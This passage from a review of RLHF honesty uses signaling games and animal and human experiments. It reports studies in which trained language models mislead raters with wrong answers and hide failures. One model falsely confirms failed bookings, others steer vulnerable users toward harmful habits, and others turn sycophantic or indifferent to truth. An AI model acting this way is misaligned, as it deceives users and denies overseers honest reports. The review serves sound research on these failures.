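where γ sets its strength and sensitivity measures how easily training shifts the score. Suppose answer A scores 8 but is worth 5, while answer B scores 7 and is worth 7. If γ is 0.1 and the sensitivity is 4, A's reward falls to 6.8 and B's stays at 7, so B now wins. Since developers do not know the true value, another version looks at how the score changed when the reward model was last retrained. A falling score suggests that the reward model had overrated the answer.

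Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a language model with about a billion parameters. Another model judged the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the correct preferences beat standard training in 63% of comparisons, and the version without that access won 55%. Nearly half of the second version's comparisons were ties, so this more practical version has only weak support so far.

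The theory also gives less reason to expect honesty than the name "foresighted" suggests. The exact steering term favors any answer that raises future scores, including one that leads the reward model to overrate other answers. The correction favors accuracy because it uses only an answer's own score and the simulated judgments are correct. If a misleading answer fools the evaluator, the reward model learns the evaluator's mistake during retraining. The answer's score should then not fall, so the practical version of the correction does not penalize it.

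Wolf and colleagues found that retraining usually helps. They ran four rounds with small language models, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. The gap between the trained reward and the judge's reward tended to shrink with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

The results were best when each reward model was trained on the judgments from all earlier rounds. In the small neural-network simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the reward model trained on a moving window of only 50 examples, which may help explain why retraining did so much worse there. Wolf and colleagues also found that continuing to train the previous round's policy often failed to undo early exploitation, and that restarting from the original model was more reliable. But their judge defined what counted as correct, so their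 experiments do not test whether retraining helps when the judge is mistaken.

### Evaluators' beliefs about the model

In the installation examples, the outcome depends on what the evaluator assumes about an agent whose work is partly hidden. Evaluators also make assumptions about an agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An evaluator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, but a less skilled car trained on that preference can drive off the cliff.

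In their preference model, people judge an action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as they expect. For a simple setting with noiseless preferences and a separate choice for each situation, they prove that if a mistaken belief makes the evaluator misjudge an action's value by δ, the trained agent's total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). The weight on each later step relative to the one before is now γ. With δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2.

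In another simulation, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.4 with an evaluator who knew this and −8.5 with one who assumed the agent had perfect control. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming perfect control did better than the accurate belief, with an average return of 3.1 against 1.5.

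To test whether beliefs affect real judgments, Dandekar and colleagues showed people a video of a simulated car driving either safely or badly, then asked them to compare other clips. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen bad driving preferred cautious clips more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers given with very high confidence, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators representative samples of the agent's current behavior. The study concerned skill, but such samples could also correct a mistaken level of suspicion if they reveal what the agent normally hides.

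Developers could also try to correct for the evaluator's beliefs after collecting the judgments. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the correction produced the best policy in all but the CUDA example with 50% suspicion. In that example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so developers can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the judgments fit a value of 10 for each as well as they fit 0 for the honest success and 20 for the success where the agent would have hidden a failure. Collecting more comparisons of the same logs would not show which values are right, and choosing the wrong ones rewards a policy of hiding failures.

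### Where the signaling analogy breaks down

In the checking game without commitment, bluffing settles at k/(dL) whatever the penalty. This result does not apply to a reward model with fixed parameters, because such a model does not adapt. The comparison between the rewards for bluffing and for admission still applies, but the odds formula replaces k/(dL) as the estimate of how much bluffing results. Penalties matter again, because anything that narrows the gap between the two rewards reduces the final share of bluffs.

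The evaluator's adaptation also has less effect than one might expect. Lang and colleagues prove that if a perfectly rational evaluator knows the agent's policy, the policy's average apparent value equals its true value. In the CUDA example, such an evaluator would rate the policy that always hides failures 3 and honest logging 3.5, so a developer who compared finished policies this way would choose honest logging.

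But training rewards one piece of work at a time, while the evaluator's belief stays roughly constant. With r at 1, hiding a failure still increases the expected reward whenever suspicion is below 83%. An evaluator who learned only from experience would not become that suspicious until five in every six silent logs came from hidden failures. The result again resembles a hybrid equilibrium.

In a signaling game, the sender can choose a different message in every state, but a language model uses the same parameters for all tasks, so training responds partly to averages across tasks. Suppose bluffing gets 0.4 more reward than an admission on 70% of tasks and 0.6 less on the other 30%, where checks are better. The average gain from bluffing is 0.1, so a model that cannot tell the two kinds of task apart will learn to bluff on all of them. If bluffing instead gets 1 less on the well-checked tasks,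 the average gain is negative, and that model will learn to be honest on all tasks. A model that can tell them apart will still bluff on the other 70%. The detection threshold therefore applies to the average over tasks that the model treats alike.

Generalization is harder to model with these games, because an equilibrium assumes that behavior fits the incentives in each situation. A trained model may bluff on tasks where bluffing was never rewarded, because it learned the habit elsewhere, and it may stay honest where a bluff would be rewarded. The thresholds and the odds formula describe the pressure that training applies, but they do not predict behavior on each task and are even less informative about tasks outside training.

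### The case for a simpler explanation

Much of this analysis does not require game theory. The identity behind the theorem by Lang and colleagues holds for any reward that contains errors, whether the evaluator was misled, tired or biased. Even random errors produce overrated answers. If eight answers are equally good and their ratings contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top-rated answer is overrated by about 0.71 on average. Training toward high ratings would favor answers that look better than they are, even if no one had hidden anything from the evaluator.

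Shapira and colleagues explain sycophancy through rater bias alone. They compare agreeing answers with correcting ones and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the average is positive and the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward, and light training makes them more common. Light training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it more often than not. For example, if they prefer it 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative and agreement becomes less common.

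They also had several public reward models score answers to questions in which the user suggested something false. Some answers agreed with the user and others corrected the user. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. This account doesn't assume that the evaluator reasons about the model's strategy.

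When the reward model is fixed, the simpler explanation is enough. Training produces more of whatever the reward model overrates, and a better-informed rater would reduce the problem. Game theory becomes useful when the evaluator's behavior depends on the trained model's, as in the checking game.

The remedy still depends on the source of the error. Averaging four independent ratings of each answer would halve the random errors in the earlier example, so the top answer would be overrated by only 0.36. Averaging would not help with a hidden CUDA failure, because all four raters would read the same log, which doesn't show the failure.

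## Signaling games played by animals, people and language models

The results so far describe what senders and receivers would do if they responded fully to their payoffs, which real ones may not do. Biologists can observe animals whose payoffs are food, rank and survival, and experimenters can set payoffs for people in a laboratory or describe them to a language model in a prompt.

### Punishment for a false badge

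The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* has black markings on its face. In North American populations, wasps with more broken-up markings tend to be larger and to rank higher. The markings don't clearly take extra resources to produce, so a weak wasp could apparently gain by having a strong wasp's markings. In 2004, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered wasps' markings with paint. Untreated wasps fought these rivals for unusually long, as Milius reports in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*. Fights were not unusually long when the paint preserved the rival's natural pattern.

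In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) investigated what reveals that a badge is false. They painted some wasps to resemble the top quarter of the population, and gave some a hormone-like compound that makes wasps behave more dominantly. In each of 81 trials, a treated or control wasp spent two hours with an untreated rival of nearly the same weight.

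Rivals were more aggressive toward wasps with a strong face and ordinary behavior than toward any other group. They were no more aggressive toward wasps with both a strong face and dominant behavior than toward the controls, so they were responding to the mismatch and not to the face alone. Wasps that had an ordinary face but behaved dominantly were not attacked more, but their contests more often ended with neither wasp submitting.

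Testing a badge is a burden on the rival, which has to keep fighting to do it. Tibbetts and Izzo argue that the rival also benefits. A wasp that looks strong but acts weak may be beatable, and a rival that fights on can win a higher rank than it would by trusting the badge. This benefit is like the bonus for exposing false answers in the checking game. Wasps act on the badge without testing it in short contests over something of little value, but they challenge it when the resource is valuable.

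Because the researchers created the cheats, these experiments show what happens to wasps with false badges but not how common such wasps are in nature. The markings may also work as a badge only in some populations. In the species' native Europe, *Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population* (Branconi, Baracchi and colleagues, 2018) found no sign that wasps use the markings to assess rivals, and Green reached the same conclusion in a thesis on a Spanish population.

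### False alarms that keep working

Fork-tailed drongos, birds of southern Africa, warn other animals about predators. They also give false alarms, then take the food that the fleeing animals leave behind. The biologist Tom Flower tracked 50 drongos in the Kalahari Desert for eleven months. According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, the drongos got about a quarter of their calories by stealing from meerkats and from birds called pied babblers, and half of these thefts involved a false alarm.

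A babbler has no safe way to check an alarm, because a real hawk may strike while the babbler looks. Suppose a babbler loses food worth F by fleeing and loses L on average by ignoring a real alarm. Fleeing is worthwhile if the share of true alarms exceeds F/L. If L is 50 times F, the babbler should flee even when 97 alarms in 100 are false. The observations fit this account. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes babblers as better defended against predators because they respond to drongo alarms, though they have to tolerate the false ones. The University of Cape Town reports that drongos gave false alarms most often for small, low-value items held by larger species, which are better at defending their food. A small item also makes F small, so the target has less reason to stay.

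Babblers grow skeptical of repeated alarms. In playback experiments described by National Geographic (2014), they ignored an alarm after hearing the same type three times, but fled if the third alarm was a different species' call. Drongos exploit this by varying their calls. When 42 drongos made 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target, they changed the call in 74 of those attempts. *African bird steals food by imitating warning calls* (2014) reports that drongos can copy up to 51 alarms.

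The babblers are therefore skeptical of a particular call, not of every call the drongo makes. Retraining a reward model can have the same weakness.

Receivers can defend themselves better against deception if they recognize individual senders. Siberian jays live in groups, and intruding neighbors sometimes give false warnings to get at a group's food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to breeding jays in the wild. The birds fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbor or a stranger. This limits deception without requiring the jays to check each warning, but they also respond less to truthful strangers.

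### Bluffing about strength

Male green anoles are lizards with a colored throat fan, called a dewlap, whose size normally reflects how hard they can bite. *When the Times Get Tough the Lizards Start Lying* describes an experiment in which underfed males developed bright dewlaps without the matching bite force. Growing a dewlap takes resources, but that evidently did not keep the signal honest. The lizards grew up in separate cages, so no rival tested them, and the researchers suggest that social feedback may restrain exaggeration in the wild. The experiment shows how a bluff can arise, but not how often wild males bluff or what happens to them when they do.

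A male fiddler crab's large claw is both a signal and a weapon, so rivals can test the signal more directly by fighting him. According to *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws*, a claw built only for signaling would take less energy to grow and wave, but its owner could not defend a territory. The risk of losing a territory deters bluffing only if rivals sometimes fight.

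Researchers can rarely change the cost of a signal in the wild. *Why not lie?* reports a game with controlled payoffs in which pairs of captive blue jays acted as signaler and receiver. When the birds' interests agreed, signalers were consistently honest at any signal cost. When their interests conflicted, signalers were often dishonest if the cost was low, and much less often if it was high. Both results match the theory. But raising the cost of a signal usually raises the cost of a false one too, so the experiment does not show which of these costs matters for honesty.

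### Separating the price of honesty from the cost of cheating

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Szabolcs Számadó, Flóra Samu and Károly Takács varied the two separately. They had 196 students in Budapest play a game for money. In each round, a computer assigned each student to be a receiver, a high-quality sender or a low-quality sender. The sender chose one of two symbols, and the receiver decided whether to hand over a resource. Any sender who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. The receiver earned the same for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

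One variable was the price a high-quality sender paid for the stronger signal, which was 100 forints, zero, or minus 100 (a payment to the sender). The other was how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one. This difference was zero for everyone, 1,500 for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. Full honesty is an equilibrium only in the last case, where a liar spends an extra 1,500 to gain 1,200 and an honest high-quality sender spends an extra 200.

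| Extra cost of the stronger signal | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 for everyone | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

The price of the honest signal did not significantly affect honesty, which was 60% when high-quality senders paid for the signal, 57% when it was free and 59% when they received money for it. The figure in the table's first row needs careful interpretation, because neither symbol had a fixed meaning when both cost the same. Some groups developed their own conventions, which cancel out in the average, but their receivers still did no better than chance.

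Even the best treatment fell well short of full honesty, mostly because many high-quality senders didn't choose the stronger signal. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders chose the weaker signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders chose the stronger one. The payoffs help explain this difference, since the students responded more reliably when the incentive was larger. Receivers gave the resource after 80% of strong signals and 36% of weak ones. At those rates, choosing the stronger signal raised a high-quality sender's average earnings by about 330 forints and lowered a low-quality sender's by about 970.

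Some players were also honest at their own expense. When the stronger signal cost everyone an extra 1,500, nobody could profit by sending it, but high-quality senders still used it more than low-quality ones did. The researchers suggest that people may generally prefer to tell the truth, or that the design may have encouraged honesty, because players changed roles from round to round and both receivers and high-quality senders gain from an honest system.

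The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Rubin and colleagues (2020) on the hybrid equilibrium. In a game with conflicting interests, participants developed partly informative communication, as the theory predicts. The comparison group had shared interests, so the experiment does not show whether signal costs or differences between senders kept the signals informative.

### Checking half of a claim

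These receivers had to act on the signal alone. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) let some receivers check part of what the sender knew. At the University of Nottingham, 540 people played a card game for 30 rounds, keeping the same role but changing partners. The sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and reported their values to the receiver. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions, or at least 9 in others. The sender earned a point if the receiver accepted the hand, and the receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. Depending on the session, the receiver saw no cards, chose one to look at, or saw one that the sender chose.

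In this game, a sender caught lying gets nothing, but a sender who admits to a bad hand almost always gets nothing too, because the receiver rejects it. The loss from exposure, L in the first section's formula, is therefore about zero, and lying is the better choice unless detection is certain. Checks should then give receivers better information without making senders more honest, which is roughly what happened.

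| Total for a good hand | Card the receiver sees | Bad hands reported truthfully | Correct decisions | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | None | 12% | 52% | 63% |
| 11 | Receiver's choice | 19% | 78% | 85% |
| 11 | Sender's choice | 20% | 77% | 83% |
| 9 | None | 16% | 64% | 72% |
| 9 | Receiver's choice | 19% | 87% | 88% |
| 9 | Sender's choice | 23% | 83% | 89% |

The last column estimates how often receivers would have been right if they had made the best use of what senders told and showed them. The small increases in truthful reporting of bad hands were not statistically significant. Some people stayed honest when lying paid, but no treatment had more than three senders who told the truth every time. Burdea and colleagues note that in some other cheap-talk experiments people lied nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 20% in studies of individual decisions. One explanation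 they mention is that a conflict of interest weakens people's reluctance to lie.

Receivers who had no card to look at failed to benefit from the honesty in the messages. When a good hand needed 11, 56% of hands were bad, so a receiver who ignored every message and rejected every hand would have been right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the actual receivers.

When receivers could choose which card to check, they found a false claim in about 30% of the hands that senders had called good, and they rejected nearly all of those hands. Checks also led senders to inflate more of their bad hands to exactly 11, the minimum for a good hand. The share rose from 22% without checks to 42% when the receiver chose the card. For example, a sender with a 7 and a 2 could claim a 7 and a 4, which misreports only the lower card.

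A receiver can do well in this game without exposing such lies. For example, the receiver can always check the higher claim and accept only if that claim is true, the card is at least 7 and the sender has claimed a good hand. If senders adapt to this rule, the receiver accepts every hand with a card of 7 or more and rejects the rest. Of the 81 possible hands, 45 contain such a card, and 33 of those are good. The other 36 hands include 33 bad ones. The receiver is therefore right for 66 of the 81 hands (81%), the best that any equilibrium allows.

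The actual receivers checked the higher claim only about 65% of the time, more like random auditors, and their 78% was not significantly lower. They also did not do significantly worse when senders chose which card to show. Senders nearly always showed the higher one, and receivers adjusted by demanding higher values before they accepted.

### Language models playing games described in a prompt

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 language models without instructing any of them to deceive. Each model played games in which two players choose between options A and B. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so their interests are opposed. In Stag Hunt, both players can get their best result by cooperating. In Nihilism, every outcome is worth zero.

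The model normally chose first and then wrote a free message to the other player, who would choose last. Taylor and Bergen counted how often the message named one option when the model had chosen the other. They ran each condition 144 times per model.

Payoffs affected how often many of the models sent false messages. Eleven of the 18 sent significantly more false messages in Matching Pennies than in Nihilism. Eleven also sent more in Matching Pennies when the other player had yet to choose than when that player had already chosen and the message could not change the outcome. A fixed habit of writing inaccurate messages would not produce these differences.

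Only four models sent significantly more false messages in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt, although a conflict of interest should make the most difference in that comparison. In Stag Hunt, models announced the cooperative option but chose the safe one in 244 runs, and did the reverse in 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves in case the other player did not cooperate. They also consider another explanation, that some models handled the numbers in the payoff table poorly.

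The highest rate of false messages in Matching Pennies was about 50%. At that rate, messages carry no information if the model chooses each option equally often. Lying every time would not help the model, because a partner who knew that every message was false could reverse it. When sending a message doesn't directly affect payoffs and the players' interests are opposed, theory predicts that messages carry no information. A model that lied in a fifth of its runs would still give its partner considerable information, as some of the Nottingham senders did when they admitted to bad hands.

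Models that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to adjust more to the incentives. For example, scores on a causal reasoning test correlated at 0.57 with the increase in false messages from Nihilism to Matching Pennies. Two models trained for extended reasoning also sent substantially more false messages in Matching Pennies than their ordinary counterparts, but reasoning models usually receive more of other kinds of training too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. All 18 models, which include GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, are much less capable than current ones, and their rates of false messages may not apply to newer models.

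Instructions had large but uneven effects. Adding a reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced false messages in eight models. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still sent them at a fairly high rate. In a follow-up test, Llama 3 70B sent far fewer false messages in Matching Pennies when the prompt explicitly stated what the other player knew. Any single rate is hard to interpret because the results are so sensitive to wording.

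The experiment assumed that the other player was trusting, and no person received the messages, so it measured how often models wrote false messages but not whether anyone would have believed them. Two-by-two games are also common in the text that models learn from, so a model could have picked up bluffing in Matching Pennies there, though written discussions of games with free-form messages are much rarer.

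A more basic difference from approval training is that the points in these prompts never changed a model's parameters, whereas a drongo eats the food it steals and the students kept their winnings. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to a description of incentives, while approval training changes a model through rewards that the prompt need not mention. A model that is truthful in every game could still learn to hand in broken code if raters kept approving it, and a model that bluffs in Matching Pennies could learn to admit failures if its training rewarded admissions more.

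## Training experiments with approval as the reward

Experiments that train a model on human approval can show three different things. Approval may rise without the work getting better. Evaluators may become worse at spotting errors. The model's statements may differ from what it represents as true, judging by the information in its prompt or its answers to separate questions about the same facts. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

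### Wrong answers that raters approve

The study by Wen and colleagues, the source of the opening example of a broken program, used paid human raters to measure approval and error-spotting. It also included a reading task in which the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time for most people to read the whole passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

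Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated human judgments of arguments about such questions. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. Raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

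| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments by raters | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Raters also became worse at spotting errors, approving up to 24.1 percentage points more of the wrong answers on the reading task and 18.3 points more on the programming task. With the first reward model, they did worse than chance.

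Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain this result. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Its wrong arguments on the reading task were more consistent and used invented evidence more effectively.

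The programming figures imply that raters caught 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% afterward. If approval earns 1 and a caught failure earns 0, an admission of failure would have to earn 0.30 to match the average reward for a wrong program before training, and 0.48 afterward. The checking game used a fixed detection probability, but here training against a weak check lowered it.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

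The study did not establish what the models represented as true. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the model trained with RLHF. The probe did little better than chance, although a similar one had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The probe may have missed a sign that the answers were wrong, or the model may have contained no such sign.

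### The dispute over missing information

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found problems that the original paper had not mentioned. On the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model in training. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified nearly nine in ten as insufficient.

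The reward models received even less information, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without any of the passage, they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it against the text. In signaling-game terms, the sender usually did not know the hidden state and the receiver could not verify the message, so the sender's best strategy was to guess and argue well.

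The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense, hard-to-read code.

Chandna and colleagues reran one experiment, the reading task with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. With the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, from about 50% to more than 70%.

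In another experiment, Chandna and colleagues withheld the full passage again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. The full passage therefore made a large difference to what the model could learn, but its absence alone does not explain the original fall in accuracy. They concluded that reward hacking had disappeared, because they define it as rising reward with falling accuracy. But if reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, the model would still be gaining approval without giving better answers.

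In their reanalysis, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, test the other reading reward model or retrain the programming model. They said they would be somewhat surprised if the problems they found accounted for most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that these experiments provide little evidence about how strongly standard RLHF produces that effect.

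In a reply published with the reanalysis, the original researchers said they had made the reward models flawed on purpose. They argued that a person with three minutes cannot check a long article either, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage imitates realistic supervision. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs and that they had never prompted or trained the models to deceive people. They acknowledged that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

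This reply is more convincing about the reward models than about the model in training. Hurried raters are common, but a developer would not normally train a model to answer questions about text it has not received. The human ratings are still valid measurements, since people did approve more of these wrong answers. But most of the reading errors cannot count as statements against the model's knowledge, because it lacked the information to tell that they were wrong. The programming task is better evidence that approval training can make errors harder to spot.

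### Learning which users to mislead

In an earlier experiment that Carroll helped lead, the model did have the relevant information. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the updated model took part in the next round.

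In one setting, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The false confirmations contradicted information in the model's prompt. This behavior resembles the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues derived mathematically.

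Another setting involved users who described a harmful habit or temptation, such as drug use. Only some of them, whom the researchers called gameable, gave positive feedback when the model encouraged the behavior. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the gameable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them from other cues.

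As with tasks that differ in how well raters check them, the result depends on whether the model can tell which users approve of encouragement. If only 2% do, encouraging everyone would lower the average reward, but encouraging only that 2% raises it. The model has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, because it usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in conversations with vulnerable users, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

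Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Like the lying cost described by Bertomeu and Cheynel, the filter discouraged false statements, and the model learned to hide the failure without making one.

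When the researchers let a trained model write its reasoning before replying to users with harmful habits, it almost always justified encouragement as good for the user. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this is weak evidence of what the model represented as true. The booking setting provides better evidence because the tool's error message was in the prompt.

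All the users were simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected harmful replies to gain approval, and wrote the users' instructions to match. The experiment shows what training does when such feedback exists, but not how common the feedback is. Approval rose while the quality of the help fell, and some statements contradicted information the model had. The experiment did not test whether users became worse at spotting errors, because they could never see that a booking had failed.

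### How much raters favor agreement

Records of real preferences can show how often people reward a model for agreeing with them. In the best-known early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected which answer people preferred.

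Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. When the researchers optimized answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Shapira and colleagues note that work from this period often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both made sycophancy grow.

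This analysis counted all agreement together, although users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with mistaken ones. They used a language model to grade answers in the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. The last of these collects judgments from people in five countries. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

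| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

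In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, people favored agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal one was invalid. Chatbot Arena voters showed the opposite pattern. Community Alignment raters slightly preferred answers that did not validate the invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters generally teach models to flatter.

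A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when the answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. If people split that way on a given prompt, the usual preference formula would give the more agreeable answer a reward lead of about 0.36. By the odds formula from the section on mathematical models, with a penalty strength β of 0.1, training would then raise that answer's share of the model's responses from 1% to about 26%. Whether training has this effect on mistaken claims depends on the raters, as the last row of the table shows.

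Many developers now use language models as judges, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how a judge's instructions affect training. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model against judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed these values. Emphasizing the values rather than suppressing them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, a modest effect given how the values were chosen. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it.

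These analyses show what people choose but not why. A rater who prefers an agreeable wrong answer may have missed the error, or noticed it and liked the answer anyway. Better checking would help only in the first case. Preference data can therefore show an incentive to agree, but not that evaluators have become worse at spotting errors or that a model's statements differ from what it represents as true.

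### Statements that stop following beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's statements with a measure of its beliefs. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the main experiment, an AI shopping assistant helps a user who wants a product with a particular feature. The assistant has private information about the cheapest product, which may show that the product has the feature, show that it lacks the feature, or have no entry for the feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b told the user that the product had the feature.

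| Private information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose the three situations are equally common. Before RLHF, a buyer who was told that the product had the feature could be 73% confident that it did. After RLHF, that fell to 39%, not much above the 33% the buyer could assume without asking. The assistant had come close to a pooling equilibrium. A statement that the feature was absent remained about as reliable as before, but the assistant gave it in only 11% of answers, down from 27%.

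Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to each answer on a separate multiple-choice question. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. The index is near 0 when claims consistently follow or reverse beliefs, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers found that the model's claims had changed much more than its beliefs, so it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than simply more confused about it.

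The multiple-choice question only indirectly measures what a model represents as true. The index also rises when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it cannot distinguish a model that weighs each case from one that has learned to say yes habitually. Even so, this result is the most direct evidence among these experiments that approval training can separate a model's statements from its beliefs.

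Approval rose at the same time, and more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating after RLHF. The researchers also estimated how much different kinds of misleading language reduced the value of the evaluators' purchasing decisions. The loss associated with true but misleading statements nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with unsupported claims stayed at about 0.55. Checking whether each sentence is literally true would miss the statements that had become most harmful. Evaluators were more satisfied but made worse decisions, which suggests that many did not notice the problem, though the study did not directly test whether they could spot errors.

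Unsupported claims increased by 55.6% in the simulated shop, but by only 9.4% in a broader set of advice scenarios and 4.2% on political questions. Another language model did the labeling. It usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but those judges often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading.

### Models that compete for an audience

The assistant in the shop had no competitors. Competition could add pressure to mislead, since an honest message may lose to a more attractive false one. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied this with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict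 the audience's comments.

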